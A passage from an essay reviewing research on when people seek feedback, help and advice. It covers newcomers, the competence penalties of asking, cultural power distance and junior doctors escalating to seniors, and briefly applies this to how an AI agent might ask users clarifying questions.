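Employees with more role ambiguity sought no more feedback than others on average, and those with more uncertainty sought slightly less. Under the rule for asking, though, an employee who is less sure of her best guess has more to gain from a question. Feedback researchers expected the same, and Anseel and colleagues quote Morrison calling the wish to reduce uncertainty the dominant motive for seeking feedback.

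The result for uncertainty is less surprising given that the hypothesis was about whether employees doubt that good performance leads to rewards such as promotion. An employee who doubts this has less reason to find out how well she is performing. The correlation also comes from only three studies with 651 people in total.

Role ambiguity, or doubt about what the job includes, is closer to the newcomer's problem. Across nine studies, its average correlation with asking for feedback was zero, but the correlation varied widely between settings. It is estimated to be below −.29 in about a tenth of settings and above .29 in another tenth. So the employees who are least sure of their role ask a good deal more than their colleagues in some workplaces and a good deal less in others.

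Anseel and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the average. An employee who is confused in January may ask a lot of questions and understand her job by March. Her questions would be associated with ambiguity in a January survey, but with clarity in a March survey that covered the past few months. If studies survey people at different stages, the two patterns could cancel out.

An unapproachable manager could both leave employees confused and keep them from asking. Employees who had a good relationship with their supervisor asked for more feedback, with a correlation of .43, though from only three studies. Whitaker and colleagues (2007) studied 170 pairs of subordinates and supervisors, and found that subordinates who saw their workplace as supportive of feedback sought more of it, understood their roles better and received higher performance ratings. The link between having supportive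 coworkers and seeking feedback from them depended on how much effort it took.

In the 2024 meta-analysis by Bauer and colleagues, newcomers who sought more feedback tended to have clearer roles. A manager who waits for the most confused newcomer to ask for feedback may therefore wait a long time.

The evidence on confidence is mixed. In the 2015 meta-analysis, self-efficacy, or confidence in one's ability to do a particular task, correlated with feedback seeking at .21 across five studies. But NYU Stern's *Encouraging More Feedback Seeking at Work* describes five other studies in which highly confident people sought less feedback, except when they imagined the world from other people's viewpoints. Confident people may find asking less threatening but also less necessary.

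### Criticism and performance

Criticism does not seem to stop people from seeking feedback. People who received more negative feedback also sought more feedback, with a correlation of .26. Anseel and colleagues give the overall correlation as .46 in their discussion, but their table shows that this figure applies only to inquiry and comes from one study of 387 people. That study is probably Ashford and Tsui (1991), which examined 387 managers and their tendency to seek negative feedback, which is different from receiving it. The .46 may therefore have more to do with managers who ask for criticism than with how people respond to it.

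Concern for appearances doesn't always stop people from asking either. Employees who were eager to demonstrate their competence sought somewhat more feedback than others (.20, from seven studies), even though asking could expose a weakness. Perhaps they thought feedback would help them outperform their colleagues, or that asking would impress the boss.

The weak link with job performance is more of a problem for the framework, because better performance is one of the main benefits feedback is supposed to bring. At a correlation of .13, about 54% of the employees who ask more than the median would also perform above the median, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation is even weaker for feedback seeking as a whole, and it varies enough between settings to be negative in some of them.

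Feedback may still be useful despite this result. Employees who perform badly may seek more of it because they need it, which would hide any benefit in a survey taken at a single time. They may also get poor answers. Anseel and colleagues found almost no studies of how supervisors responded to requests, and too few studies that followed people over time to settle whether feedback seeking improves performance. Bălăceanu, Vîrgă and Maricuțoiu (2021) later limited a meta-analysis to studies that followed people over time, but used it to examine which resources lead people to seek feedback, and covered the outcomes in a systematic review.

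Subodha Kumar and colleagues examined records of about 11,000 feedback exchanges in four organizations. According to the Fox School of Business's *Seek and Ye Shall Find*, employees who sought feedback tended to get lower scores, but also more detailed and more positively worded comments. The lower scores could mean that people judge more strictly when asked, or that struggling employees ask more often. People who gave feedback anonymously tended to write short comments or none, so anonymity may leave employees without the detail they wanted. Employees who sought feedback were also more likely to value thoughtful comments over high ratings, and to ask again even after a low score.

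## Do people who ask look less competent? The advice-seeking experiments

Employees who expect asking to make them look incompetent ask less. In *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice*, Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer (2015) measured what other people think of someone who asks. They concluded that the fear is usually mistaken, because people who asked for advice looked more competent than people who didn't. Other experimenters have found the opposite. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in who asks, what they ask about and who judges them.

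### The 2015 experiments

The project consisted of five experiments with about 1,500 participants, according to Quartz's *Asking for advice at work makes you seem smart, not stupid*. Gino and Brooks describe several of them in Scientific American's *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression*. In one, 199 students answered seven IQ-test questions. The experimenters paid half of the students $1 for each correct answer and the other half $1 for each point a partner gave them when rating their competence from 1 to 7. Before starting, each student could ask the partner for advice, send a friendly greeting or send nothing. Among students paid for correct answers, 73.5% asked for advice, compared with 32.7% of those paid for seeming competent.

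This difference probably overstates how much students feared asking. Those who were paid according to their rating earned nothing directly from a correct answer, so they had less use for advice. But they would have had a financial reason to ask if they had expected it to raise their rating, and two-thirds of them didn't ask. Most of them therefore seem not to have expected asking to help their image, though some may have thought it would make no difference.

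Another experiment tested how people judge someone who asks them for advice. After 170 students had done a timed brain teaser, each got a message from an anonymous partner who was about to do the same one. Some messages contained only a friendly greeting, while others also asked for advice. Students who were asked for advice rated their partner as more competent and said they would be more likely to go to that partner for advice on a similar task.

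Brooks and colleagues found that asking for advice makes people look more competent only when the task is hard, they ask the person who is rating them, and that person knows the subject. On an easy task, asking made no difference to the rating. When the experimenters had people name their weak areas, such as sports or geography, and then approached them for advice on one of these, the puzzled advisers rated the person who asked as less competent.

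Brooks told Entrepreneur that advisers need only see themselves as experts compared with the person asking. Askers may meet this condition fairly often without trying. Marino-Fages (2026), in *Do People Know Who Knows?*, asked 1,162 people whom they went to for advice and whom they spent time with. Those who knew more about finance and economics were disproportionately likely to be named as advisers.

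Rowsey (2022), in *Seeking Advice in the Workplace*, objects that the partner in these experiments asks before starting the task. A request at that stage can look like good preparation, whereas an employee often asks because she is stuck. Liljenquist and Galinsky partly answer this objection with an experiment in which MBA students acted out a performance review where a junior manager received unexpectedly bad marks. Junior managers who then asked how to improve struck the students playing the boss as more likable and more competent than those who didn't.

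After doubts arose about some of Gino's other work, her co-authors set up Many Co-Authors, a site that records where the data came from for 138 papers she wrote with others. It publishes the authors' answers without checking them. Because the site covers all her joint papers, a paper's presence there is no evidence against it. The doubts do make independent tests of the advice experiments more valuable. In 2022, Rowsey knew of no other paper on how competent advice seekers look.

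### Why being asked might flatter

Brooks and colleagues think that a request for advice flatters the adviser. An adviser who considers himself knowledgeable concludes that the asker has noticed, and credits her with good judgment. Government Executive (2015) quotes their summary of the adviser's reasoning: "S/he was smart to ask for my advice because I am smart." In follow-up studies, being asked for advice made advisers more self-confident, which raised their opinion of the person asking.

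Flattery would explain the three conditions. A request can't flatter someone who is sure he knows nothing about the subject, or someone who wasn't asked. A request for help with an easy task is only a small compliment.

These experiments don't show whether people would feel flattered if a program they knew to be software asked for their advice. The partner in the experiment with 170 students was a computer program, but the students believed it was a person. Gino and Brooks also cite experiments by Chan and Sengupta, who gave people a printed advertisement in which a department store complimented their sense of fashion. People thought better of the store afterwards, even though the compliment was plainly impersonal. The effect was stronger after they had criticized themselves, and it disappeared after they had affirmed their own worth. So flattery can work without a personal relationship.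 But people know that other people run a store, and the advertisement didn't ask its readers for anything.

### Will people help, and do they mind?

An employee may also hold back because she expects a refusal or a grudging yes. In *If you need help, just ask*, Flynn and Lake (2008) sent participants to ask strangers for favors, such as lending a cell phone, filling out a questionnaire or walking with them to the campus gym. Each participant first guessed how many people they would have to approach. According to Scientific American, participants expected to need 50% more people than they did. For example, someone who needs three people to agree might expect to ask 15 but need to ask only ten, so she puts the chance of a yes at 20% when it is 30%. In some of the studies the error was larger, and participants underestimated the chance by as much as half.

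Flynn and Lake suggest that people who need help focus on how much trouble the favor will be and think too little about how awkward it is to refuse. That is only partly reassuring, because someone who agrees to avoid awkwardness may still resent the request. Zhao and Epley (2022), in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, offer a more cheerful explanation. They found that people who needed help underestimated both how willing others were to help and how good the helpers felt afterwards. If helpers mostly agree because they want to, the asker has less reason to worry about resentment.

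The underestimate may apply only to direct requests made in person. In *Ask in Person*, participants who emailed requests to strangers overestimated how many would agree. In one study, participants also overestimated how many people would help if they hinted at their need only with a look. An employee who messages a stranger in another department, or sighs at her screen hoping somebody will notice, may therefore get less help than she expects.

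In four studies, Bohns and Flynn (2010, *Why didn't you just ask?*) found that potential helpers also misjudge the situation, underestimating how much embarrassment keeps others from asking. A manager might set aside an hour a week for questions and be surprised when nobody comes.

None of this shows whether asking makes a person look less competent, because a colleague may be glad to explain how to restore a backup and still think the employee should have known how.

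### When asking lowers ratings

Rosette, Mueller and Lebel (2015), in *Are male leaders penalized for seeking help?*, found that asking for help lowered people's ratings of male leaders. They first studied 65 business students on wilderness expeditions, where the organizers made a different student the leader each day. Some of a leader's companions rated how much he or she had asked for help, and others rated the leader's competence. Men who asked for more help seemed less competent (a coefficient of −.44), while women's competence ratings were unrelated to how much they asked (.00). Because different people gave the two ratings, a companion's personal dislike of a leader can't explain the result. But struggling leaders would probably have both asked for more help and looked less competent.

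Rosette and colleagues then removed that problem in two experiments where students read about an executive named Chris Bennett. Bennett was either a man or a woman, and either asked for help in a meeting about a client or didn't. The table gives the average competence ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. It also includes a later experiment by Rowsey on team leaders and members.

| Person rated | Experiment | Asked | Did not ask |
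|---|---|---|---|
| Male executive | 255 students | 4.26 | 4.98 |
| Female executive | 255 students | 4.50 | 4.71 |
| Male executive | 103 students | 3.92 | 4.94 |
| Female executive | 103 students | 4.38 | 4.47 |
| Team leader | 605 online participants | 5.18 | 5.96 |
| Team member | 605 online participants | 4.50 | 4.78 |

The differences for male executives are about 0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Those for female executives are too small to distinguish from chance. The penalty for men was about the same in male-dominated and female-dominated companies, and for directive and collaborative leaders. Students thought a man who asked was less typical of a leader, and this explained part of the lower rating. They didn't see him as significantly weaker.

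Rowsey randomly assigned people to be team leaders or team members but told them their teammates had voted. Each then watched someone of the other rank solve an algebra problem with or without advice. Leaders who took advice looked clearly less competent than leaders who didn't. The drop for team members was smaller and could easily be chance, but the experiment doesn't rule out a modest penalty for them too.

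These results are compatible with the 2015 advice experiments. Rowsey's participants judged someone who had asked another person for help with a fairly easy problem, so the request gave them no reason to feel flattered. Rosette's students also read about a request made to someone else. When an employee asks her manager something difficult in a meeting, he might think better of her while the colleagues listening think worse of her.

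Rosette and colleagues cite two studies by Fiona Lee as evidence that leaders act as if they expect a penalty for asking. Lee found in 1997 that people of higher status ask for help less often, and in 2002 that this is especially true of men. Differences in ability can't fully explain why leaders ask less. In another of Rowsey's experiments, some of the 204 participants were randomly named team leaders. They were no more confident in their math than team members, but only 31% of them asked for advice on an algebra problem, compared with 55% of members. Leaders also solved the problem less often (41%, compared with 62% of members).

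The evidence on gender is less clear outside leadership. Rowsey had 809 people read an email in which a recently hired employee asks a colleague for advice. They rated the employee's competence at 4.21 when the name was Mark and 4.31 when it was Jennifer, a difference that could be due to chance. Both Mark and Jennifer asked for advice, so the study doesn't show whether either would have been rated more competent for not asking.

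### Hints, whole solutions and effort

Psychologists distinguish autonomous help-seeking, which is asking for a hint or explanation in order to solve a problem yourself, from dependent help-seeking, which is asking someone else to solve it. Asking for advice is usually closer to the autonomous kind. According to INFORMS's *ManSci study* (2015), Brooks and colleagues found that seeking advice differs from other ways of seeking help partly because the asker still makes the decision. David Lebel, one of Rosette's co-authors, says there that asking for advice can be an easier way to ask for help. Bennett asked for help, guidance or assistance, which may be another reason the two sets of experiments disagree.

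Rowsey came close to testing this distinction by varying how much of the advice a person used. He had 448 people watch a recording of someone who first guessed that New York City had 2 million trees. In some recordings, the estimator declined advice. In others, he accepted it, learned that the adviser's estimate was 4 million, and then kept his own figure, moved part of the way toward the adviser's, or adopted it completely.

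Viewers rated his competence 5.60 out of 7 if he declined advice and 5.34 if he took it but kept his figure, a difference that could be chance. If he moved halfway to the adviser's figure, his rating fell to 4.86, clearly lower than if he had declined. Rowsey's regression predicts a rating of about 4.0 for someone who adopts the adviser's figure completely. That person would have the most accurate answer, because the true number is 5.2 million, but the viewers didn't know the true number.

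Effort before asking also affects how competent people look. Rowsey showed nearly 800 people versions of an email in which Mark asks a colleague how to merge two sets of customer records. They rated Mark's competence at 4.39 if he had already worked on the problem for a reasonable time, and 4.05 if he had asked sooner. Mark also looked slightly better if his manager had called the task difficult (4.33) than if the manager had called it easy (4.11).

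Rowsey chose these times by asking a separate group how long an employee should try before seeking advice. The most common answers were 30 minutes for an easy task and 75 minutes for a difficult one. In the database example, only a minute and a half of searching was worthwhile. The tasks are different, but an employee who wants to look competent may well search for much longer than is efficient.

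There is less evidence on repeated questions. Rowsey analyzed 87,751 posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Questions were less likely to get both approval and a solution if their top comment linked to another page on the site, which usually meant that someone had already answered them. The voters were judging posts, so this is only indirect evidence about what colleagues think of someone who asks twice.

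### Which questions are worth worrying about?

An employee who takes a difficult problem to someone who understands it probably won't look incompetent, especially if she has tried to solve it first and wants to finish it herself. A man in a senior position who asks his subordinates for help has more reason to worry. So does anyone who asks someone who doesn't know the subject, or who visibly hands over the whole problem. Asking an easy question seems to do no harm with the person who answers it, at least the first time, but onlookers may judge the asker more harshly.

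None of these experiments tested a case like that of the new employee with two staging databases. Mark asks how to do something that a more skilled colleague would know how to do. She asks which database her manager meant, which she couldn't have known however skilled she was. Her question should therefore be weaker evidence of incompetence than his, provided the answer isn't already in her instructions. If she is still worried, she can ask the manager privately and mention that she found both databases and checked when each was last in use.

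## Hierarchy and culture: newcomers in the United States and Hong Kong

Whether employees ask their managers questions may also depend on where they work, because people in some cultures expect subordinates to question their superiors less. Most research on feedback seeking comes from the United States, as Brutus and Cabrera note in *The Influence of Personal Values on Feedback-Seeking Behaviors* (2004). The same year, Elizabeth Morrison, Chen and Salgado compared newcomers in the United States and Hong Kong. They studied whether power distance and self-assertiveness could explain a difference in how much the two groups asked for feedback.

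Power distance is how far people with little power in a culture expect and accept that power is distributed unequally. This definition comes from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who made the term well known by comparing employees of one multinational company across many countries. In an office with high power distance, staff may think it natural for the manager to decide and for them to carry out the decision, and a question can seem like a challenge.

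*To seek or not to seek* (Leung, 2010) reports that the American newcomers in the 2004 comparison, who were more individualistic than those in Hong Kong, sought feedback on their performance more often. However, it contradicts itself on power distance, describing the Americans as lower in power distance but linking higher power distance to more feedback seeking. This may be a slip, but it makes the summary poor evidence that hierarchy discouraged the Hong Kong newcomers from asking.

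A difference between the United States and Hong Kong wouldn't by itself show that hierarchy discourages questions, since the two places differ in many other ways. Researchers would also need to find that people who accept hierarchy ask less than others in the same place, and that the gap between the two places is smaller among people with similar attitudes to hierarchy.

This is also the main objection to explaining behavior by national averages. Hofstede's scores describe societies, and a relationship that holds between countries may not hold between people within one country. A country can have a high average score while many of its employees are happy to contradict their boss.

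### How culture might change the question

Sully de Luque and Sommer (2000), in *The Impact of Culture on Feedback-Seeking Behavior*, proposed that culture affects the drawbacks people see in asking and the way they ask. They grouped cultural differences into four "syndromes" and used earlier research to derive predictions, which they didn't test.

| Syndrome | What differs | Main predictions |
|---|---|---|
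| Specific or holistic | Whether people keep business and personal relations apart | In holistic cultures, people worry more about losing face, and hint and watch more. In specific cultures, they worry more about effort and misreading, and ask directly. |
| Tolerance for ambiguity | How threatening people find unclear situations | When much is uncertain, people with low tolerance seek more feedback, and the drawbacks deter them less. |
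| Individualism or collectivism | Whether personal or group goals come first | Collectivists seek as much feedback as individualists, but hint and watch more. |
| Status identity | How much rank matters; includes power distance | Where rank matters more, people see greater drawbacks, hint and watch more, and turn to peers. |

They gave three reasons why asking would be harder where rank matters more. Feedback there comes mostly from superiors, so an employee has fewer sources to check it against and is more likely to misread it. The social distance between her and her manager makes approaching him take more effort. He may also take her question as a criticism, since it implies that he or the company hasn't explained things properly.

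In such an office, the employee with two staging databases would probably ask the programmer at the next desk instead of the manager.

The syndromes can also conflict. An employee who hates ambiguity and also respects rank strongly wants to know the answer but has a strong reason not to ask. Sully de Luque and Sommer expected further trouble when the employee and manager come from different cultures. A manager used to direct questions may take an employee's silence to mean that she understands, while she is waiting for him to notice that she doesn't.

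### Comparisons across countries

Brutus and Cabrera surveyed 711 business students with work experience in six countries. The table gives the students' average answers on a five-point scale, with higher numbers meaning that they saw greater drawbacks to asking for feedback or used a method more. Mexico and China have about equally high scores on Hofstede's measure of power distance, Spain is in the middle, and the other three countries have about equally low scores.

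| Country | Perceived drawbacks | Asking directly | Asking indirectly | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.87 | 2.82 | 2.62 | 3.59 |
| China | 2.97 | 2.68 | 3.03 | 4.01 |
| Spain | 1.96 | 2.43 | 2.63 | 3.71 |
| United States | 2.35 | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.73 |
| Canada | 2.41 | 2.24 | 2.61 | 3.70 |
| Netherlands | 2.07 | 2.32 | 2.60 | 3.58 |

These averages don't follow power distance. The Mexicans saw the smallest drawbacks and asked directly the most. The Chinese saw much greater drawbacks than the Americans, and they hinted and watched more, as the 2000 model predicts. But they didn't ask directly any less. Their average was slightly higher, though the difference could easily be chance.

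Some of the differences may come from who took part. Half of the Mexicans were top executives or upper managers, compared with 8% of the Americans, and senior people may have less to fear from asking. The Chinese students also had the highest averages on three of the four measures, perhaps partly because they were more willing to agree with survey statements.

Even where the countries differ clearly, people's answers overlap a lot. If the answers roughly follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen Chinese student would report more hinting than a randomly chosen American about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries didn't differ.

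Brutus and Cabrera focused mainly on personal values and controlled for country when analyzing them. Students who valued tradition, which includes humility and respect for custom, saw slightly greater drawbacks to asking (a correlation of .11). But compared with others who saw equal drawbacks, they asked directly a little more (.13) and hinted a little more (.14). Brutus and Cabrera had predicted this because they thought people who want to fit in would find feedback more useful. The same value can therefore make asking both more uncomfortable and more worthwhile. Valuing tradition had no detectable relationship with monitoring.

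Other comparisons suggest that culture affects what people want to hear, and from whom. In *Conceptions of self and performance-related feedback in the U.S., Japan and China*, Bailey, Chen and Dou (1997) found that Americans took more initiative in seeking feedback than Japanese or Chinese respondents did. According to Leung, the Japanese and Chinese respondents still had a strong desire for feedback, particularly about their failures.

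MacDonald (2008), in *Motivational Differences in Feedback-Seeking Intentions*, asked European-Canadian and Chinese participants how likely they would be to seek feedback in various situations, which differed in features such as who would give it and whether anyone else was present. European-Canadians more strongly preferred asking a supervisor rather than a peer, which fits the prediction about status. Among the Chinese participants, attitudes to power distance helped predict how much it mattered whether the source was a supervisor or a peer.

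Both the Chinese and the European-Canadian participants were less willing to ask in public, so this reluctance isn't limited to East Asia. The reasons may differ, though, since concern about protecting one's image predicted the reluctance only among the Chinese participants. These findings are about whether people intended to ask, which may not match what they would actually do.

Leung's own study looked at differences within one region, using 486 pairs of supervisors and subordinates in the China and Hong Kong offices of DHL Global Forwarding, a logistics company. Employees with a stronger status identity saw feedback as less useful for improving their work and more useful for making a good impression. Employees who saw feedback as more useful for their work sought more criticism, while those who saw it as more useful for their image sought more praise and less criticism. Respect for rank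 might therefore lead an employee to ask "Did you like it?" instead of "What did I get wrong?", without reducing how often she asks overall.

Leung also cites a result that conflicts with the usual prediction. In 1989, Earley and Stubblebine found that English production workers were likely to seek more feedback than American ones, although Leung describes the English workers as higher in power distance. Hofstede's scores for the two countries are close, so the comparison isn't a strong test.

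### Where seeking information is linked to more learning

The 2024 meta-analysis by Bauer and colleagues has the broadest evidence on newcomers. They divided studies between horizontal-individualistic cultures, such as the United States and Australia, and vertical-collectivistic cultures, such as China and Greece. The second group is more collectivistic and has more power distance. The division is crude, because it puts France with the United States and Japan with China, although Hofstede scored France higher in power distance than Japan.

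Only 12 of the 71 relationships they tested differed detectably between the two groups, and about four would do so by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Two of the twelve concern information seeking, and two others show the opposite pattern for help that comes from colleagues and leaders:

| Correlation | Horizontal-individualistic | Vertical-collectivistic |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking and role clarity | .18 | .32 |
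| Information seeking and task mastery | .06 | .28 |
| Mentoring and role clarity | .38 | .17 |
| Clarification by leaders and social acceptance | .26 | .03 |

Information seeking was more strongly linked to role clarity in vertical-collectivistic cultures, according to the article's figures and later discussion, although one sentence in the article mistakenly says the opposite. In those cultures, about 59% of newcomers who seek more information than the median would have above-median task mastery, compared with 52% in the others. The link between information seeking and social acceptance didn't differ significantly between the two groups of cultures.

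These figures don't show how often newcomers ask. Bauer and colleagues suggest that seeking information may be less common in vertical-collectivistic cultures, so newcomers who do it gain an advantage over their peers. It's also possible that newcomers in a hierarchical office ask only if they have an approachable manager, who would help them learn the job in other ways too. Either way, the results don't support the idea that newcomers in hierarchical cultures learn less from seeking information.

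*Sculptures or Sculptors?*, a meta-analysis of 77 studies, found a similar pattern. Organizations' efforts to settle newcomers in had larger effects than the newcomers' own initiative, but initiative mattered relatively more in more collectivistic countries. The two meta-analyses probably include many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

In *Organizational Socialization in Two Cultures*, Taormina and Bauer (2000) found more similarity than difference between the United States and Hong Kong. They measured four areas of newcomers' adjustment to an organization. All four helped to predict job satisfaction and commitment in the combined data, although their relative strengths differed somewhat between the two places. They didn't test who asks questions, but their result is a reason not to assume that newcomers in Hong Kong settle in by a completely different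 process.

### When the user is the one being asked

No published study seems to have compared how users in different countries react to an AI agent's clarifying questions. The research on people is only loosely relevant, because most of it is about the person who asks, while an agent's user is the person being asked.

Research on how superiors react to being asked consists mainly of proposals, and they conflict. Sully de Luque and Sommer thought that a superior who cares about rank might feel insulted. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Why and when newcomer career consultation behaviour attracts career mentoring from supervisors*, propose that being consulted by a newcomer affects how valued supervisors feel at work, especially for those with a higher power distance orientation. Both ideas could be right, because a newcomer who asks for career advice defers to the supervisor's experience,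 while one who asks "Which database did you mean?" draws attention to a gap in the supervisor's instruction.

A user who cares about rank may therefore want an agent to consult him about decisions but infer what he means. He may expect it to get his approval before deleting a database, but also to know which database he meant, as a good subordinate would. If so, the agent should search longer before asking what he meant, but still check with him before it deletes anything. This is a guess from research on people, and users may not think of an agent as a subordinate.

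An agent may find it especially hard to infer what such a user wants. Sully de Luque and Sommer describe "high-context" cultures, in which people convey much of their meaning through the setting, the relationship and other unspoken cues. A colleague in the room might use these cues to understand a short instruction, but an agent that receives only the text has less information. The agent may therefore most need to ask questions of the users who are least used to direct questions.

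A proposed plan is the agent's nearest equivalent to an indirect question, and it is a reasonable compromise for such users. It spares them a blunt question and shows that the agent has done some work first. But people who prefer to hint may not want others to hint to them, so the evidence on indirect questions doesn't show that users in China, for example, would prefer a plan to a question. A user who is comfortable with blunt questions may find it tedious to read a whole plan to settle one point.

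An agent shouldn't infer these preferences from a user's language or location. The overlap between the Chinese and American students suggests that such guesses would often be wrong. The user's own replies are better evidence than a national average, for example if he has twice told the agent to stop asking and use its judgment.

Even a user's strong dislike of questions should have little effect on whether an agent asks when a mistake would be serious. Suppose a question bothers one user as much as losing three minutes, and another as much as losing six. If restoring the database would take 60 minutes, the agent should be 95% sure before it guesses for the first user and 90% sure for the second. If rebuilding it would take 600 minutes, those thresholds are 99.5% and 99%, so an agent that is 97% sure should ask whichever user it is working for.

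## Junior doctors who do not call the senior clinician

A junior doctor who is unsure how to treat a patient at three in the morning can phone the senior doctor at home or manage alone. The call interrupts the senior doctor's sleep and may harm the junior's reputation, but if the junior guesses wrong, the patient suffers. Under the rule for asking, we would expect juniors to call too rarely, although most of them care a great deal about their patients, which should make them call more often than they otherwise would.

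In *Preserving professional credibility*, Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009) studied how medical trainees make this decision in three teaching hospitals in a Canadian city. They watched teams on general medical wards and in emergency departments for 216 hours and held brief interviews afterwards. They then held 36 longer interviews, using videotaped scenes to bring out influences that people might not mention unprompted. The 124 participants were 57 residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty), 28 medical students, 31 attending physicians (the senior doctors responsible for the patients) and eight nurses.

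Trainees considered how important the clinical question was, whether someone at their level should make the decision, and whether the supervisor was available and approachable. The other influences were their own skill, their wish to be independent and the fact that supervisors were evaluating them.

The junior doctors believed that asking too often, or about the wrong things, would damage their credibility, so they tried to protect it in four ways. They built a case for why the request mattered, saved requests for a good moment, worked out a plan before asking, and chose carefully whom on the team to ask. Working out a plan probably helps the patient too, since a supervisor can correct a proposal faster than come up with one from scratch. Saving a question for a good moment is riskier, because the patient may get worse in the meantime.

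This was a qualitative study, so it did not measure how often trainees kept quiet or what happened to their patients. It shows that credibility affects the decision alongside the medical facts. A companion paper, *'It's a Cultural Expectation...'* (2009), describes trainees as reluctant to ask for help unless they believe it is absolutely necessary.

Trainees may also worry about what the patient thinks. *Configurations for obtaining in-consultation assistance from supervisors in general practice training*, a survey of nearly 800 trainee family doctors, found that 19% thought asking a supervisor for help during a consultation made them look less competent to the patient. Another 57% thought it made no difference, and 25% thought it made them look better. The odds of thinking it made them look less competent were nearly four times as high among trainees with less than six months at the practice,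 though the margin of error is wide. Colleagues may excuse a question because the doctor is new, but the patient may not know or care about that.

### Fear and misjudgment

Some juniors don't call because they think they don't need to. In *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services*, Elbardissi, Regenbogen and Greenberg (2009) asked surgical residents about critical events among their patients and whether they had told the attending surgeon. According to MDedge's summary of this research, *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication*, the residents had not told the surgeon about 26 of 80 events. They thought telling the surgeon was unnecessary for patient safety in 61 of the 80.

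The residents must therefore have called about at least 35 events that they thought they could safely have left unreported, so they were not generally unwilling to call. The conversation changed the patient's care in 18 of the 54 cases in which they called. The surgeons always responded. Caprice Greenberg, one of the researchers, said that residents who did not call either did not feel empowered to or did not think it necessary.

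Studies of rapid response teams, which come to the bedside when ward staff report that a patient is deteriorating, also point to misjudgment. In one study covered by the review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, 52% of missed calls happened because staff believed they had the situation under control. In a survey of Canadian nurses, 15% mentioned fear of criticism, and 76% would alert the responsible physician before calling the team. The studies used different questions, so these percentages don't show that misjudgment is more common than fear.

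A more approachable senior doctor will get more calls from juniors who are afraid, but not from those who are wrongly confident. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research on how doctors learn under supervision, found that irritable supervisors discourage trainees from seeking support, but perhaps only when it isn't clear whether the trainee should call. It also found that clear guidance on when to call encourages trainees to seek support. Such guidance could help both groups, since confident juniors would know when they should call and nervous ones would have an excuse to.

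### What happens to patients

Greenberg and her colleagues had earlier reviewed 444 malpractice claims and found 60 cases in which a communication breakdown harmed a patient. MDedge reports that a difference in status between the two people contributed to 74% of the breakdowns, and doubt about who was responsible for communicating to 58%. The reviewers examined what happened to each patient, so this is reasonable evidence that failed communication sometimes causes harm.

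The claims are much weaker evidence about the effect of status. Junior and senior staff talk all day, usually without mishap, and the claims include none of those conversations for comparison. Some of the breakdowns were also between two attending surgeons, or between a surgeon and the patient's family, rather than cases of a junior failing to ask.

A coroner made a more direct finding about Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who developed sepsis in an English hospital and died in 2021. Her family had repeatedly said that she was getting worse, and the coroner concluded that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. One case can't show how common such delays are.

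Researchers who compare hospitals often use failure to rescue, the share of patients with a complication who then die. *How human factors affect escalation of care* (Ede, Westgate and colleagues, 2019) puts it at 10.9–13.3%. *Failure to Rescue After Surgery for Pancreatic Cancer* gives pooled rates from 7.4% to 13.2% for serious complications of this surgery, depending on which complications and how many days after surgery the researchers counted.

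Complication rates differ little between hospitals, but a patient with a complication can be three times as likely to die in one hospital as in another, according to *Human factors in escalating acute ward care*. This suggests that what staff do after a complication matters a lot, but it doesn't show that the difference comes from juniors who fail to call. *Post-Operative Care of the Cancer Patient* says staff rescue a patient in three steps. They recognize the problem, relay it and react to it. A missed call is a failure of the second step. A hospital with no free intensive care bed would fail at the third even if every junior called immediately. The same review lists the number of operations a hospital performs and its access to intensive care among the strongest influences on the death rate after complications.

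So missed or late calls have harmed individual patients, and calls often change treatment. The hospital comparisons show only that deaths vary with many features of a hospital, and they give no estimate of how many lives junior doctors would save by calling more often.

### Lists of events that always require a call

So that residents would not have to decide for themselves whether to call, representatives of four Harvard-affiliated hospitals listed events after which a resident must contact the attending surgeon at any hour of any day. The hospitals' malpractice insurers organized the collaboration. The list included moving a patient into or out of intensive care, an unplanned blood transfusion, cardiac arrest, a major wound complication and a medication error that needed treatment. Each surgical specialty added its own definitions of a significant change. According to Fierce Healthcare's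 *Harvard hospitals train residents on when to seek help from senior docs*, the training program also gives residents cards.

Arriaga, Elbardissi, Regenbogen and colleagues (2011) measured the effect in *A policy-based intervention for the reduction of communication breakdowns*. The share of critical events that residents did not pass on fell from 26 of 80 (33%) before the intervention to 1 of 47 (2%) after it. With so few events, the true rate afterwards could be as high as about 11%, which would still be a large improvement.

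The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without a control group. Residents may have called more partly because they knew researchers were interested in calls, or because of other safety efforts at the time. Still, it's hard to believe that these factors explain most of such a large drop. The result doesn't show that fewer patients died or had complications.

It also does not show how many of the additional calls were unnecessary, but a rough estimate is possible. Per 100 critical events, residents would make about 30 more calls than before. The earlier calls changed care a third of the time, but the added ones probably concern less serious events. If they change care half as often, five more patients would get different treatment, and surgeons would take 25 more calls that only confirmed the resident's plan. The extra calls seem worthwhile for an event such as an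 unplanned transfusion.

A list also gives a resident less reason to fear losing face, since a call the rules require doesn't show that she is uncertain. She can still form a plan before she calls, though surgeons may worry that she will learn less if she never decides anything alone. Douglas Smink, who led the surgical residency program at Brigham and Women's Hospital, told The Wall Street Journal, in *A Better Safety Net for Young Doctors* (2016), that residents should learn to handle problems themselves but also have a responsibility to escalate, or pass a problem to someone with more knowledge or authority.

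The last items on the Harvard list required a resident to call if she was simply concerned, or if a nurse or another doctor asked her to. A resident who is wrongly confident won't be prompted to call by her own concern, but a nurse's request can still help because it depends on someone else's judgment.

### Early-warning scores

A list works best for clear-cut events, such as a transfusion, but many patients get worse gradually. Hospitals therefore use early-warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature into a single number. Staff must call for help when the score reaches a fixed threshold, even if the patient doesn't look ill.

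Where to set the threshold depends on how many unnecessary calls a hospital will accept. In a made-up example, 20 of 1,000 patients are deteriorating:

| Threshold | Deteriorating patients found | Needless calls | Needless share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 86% |
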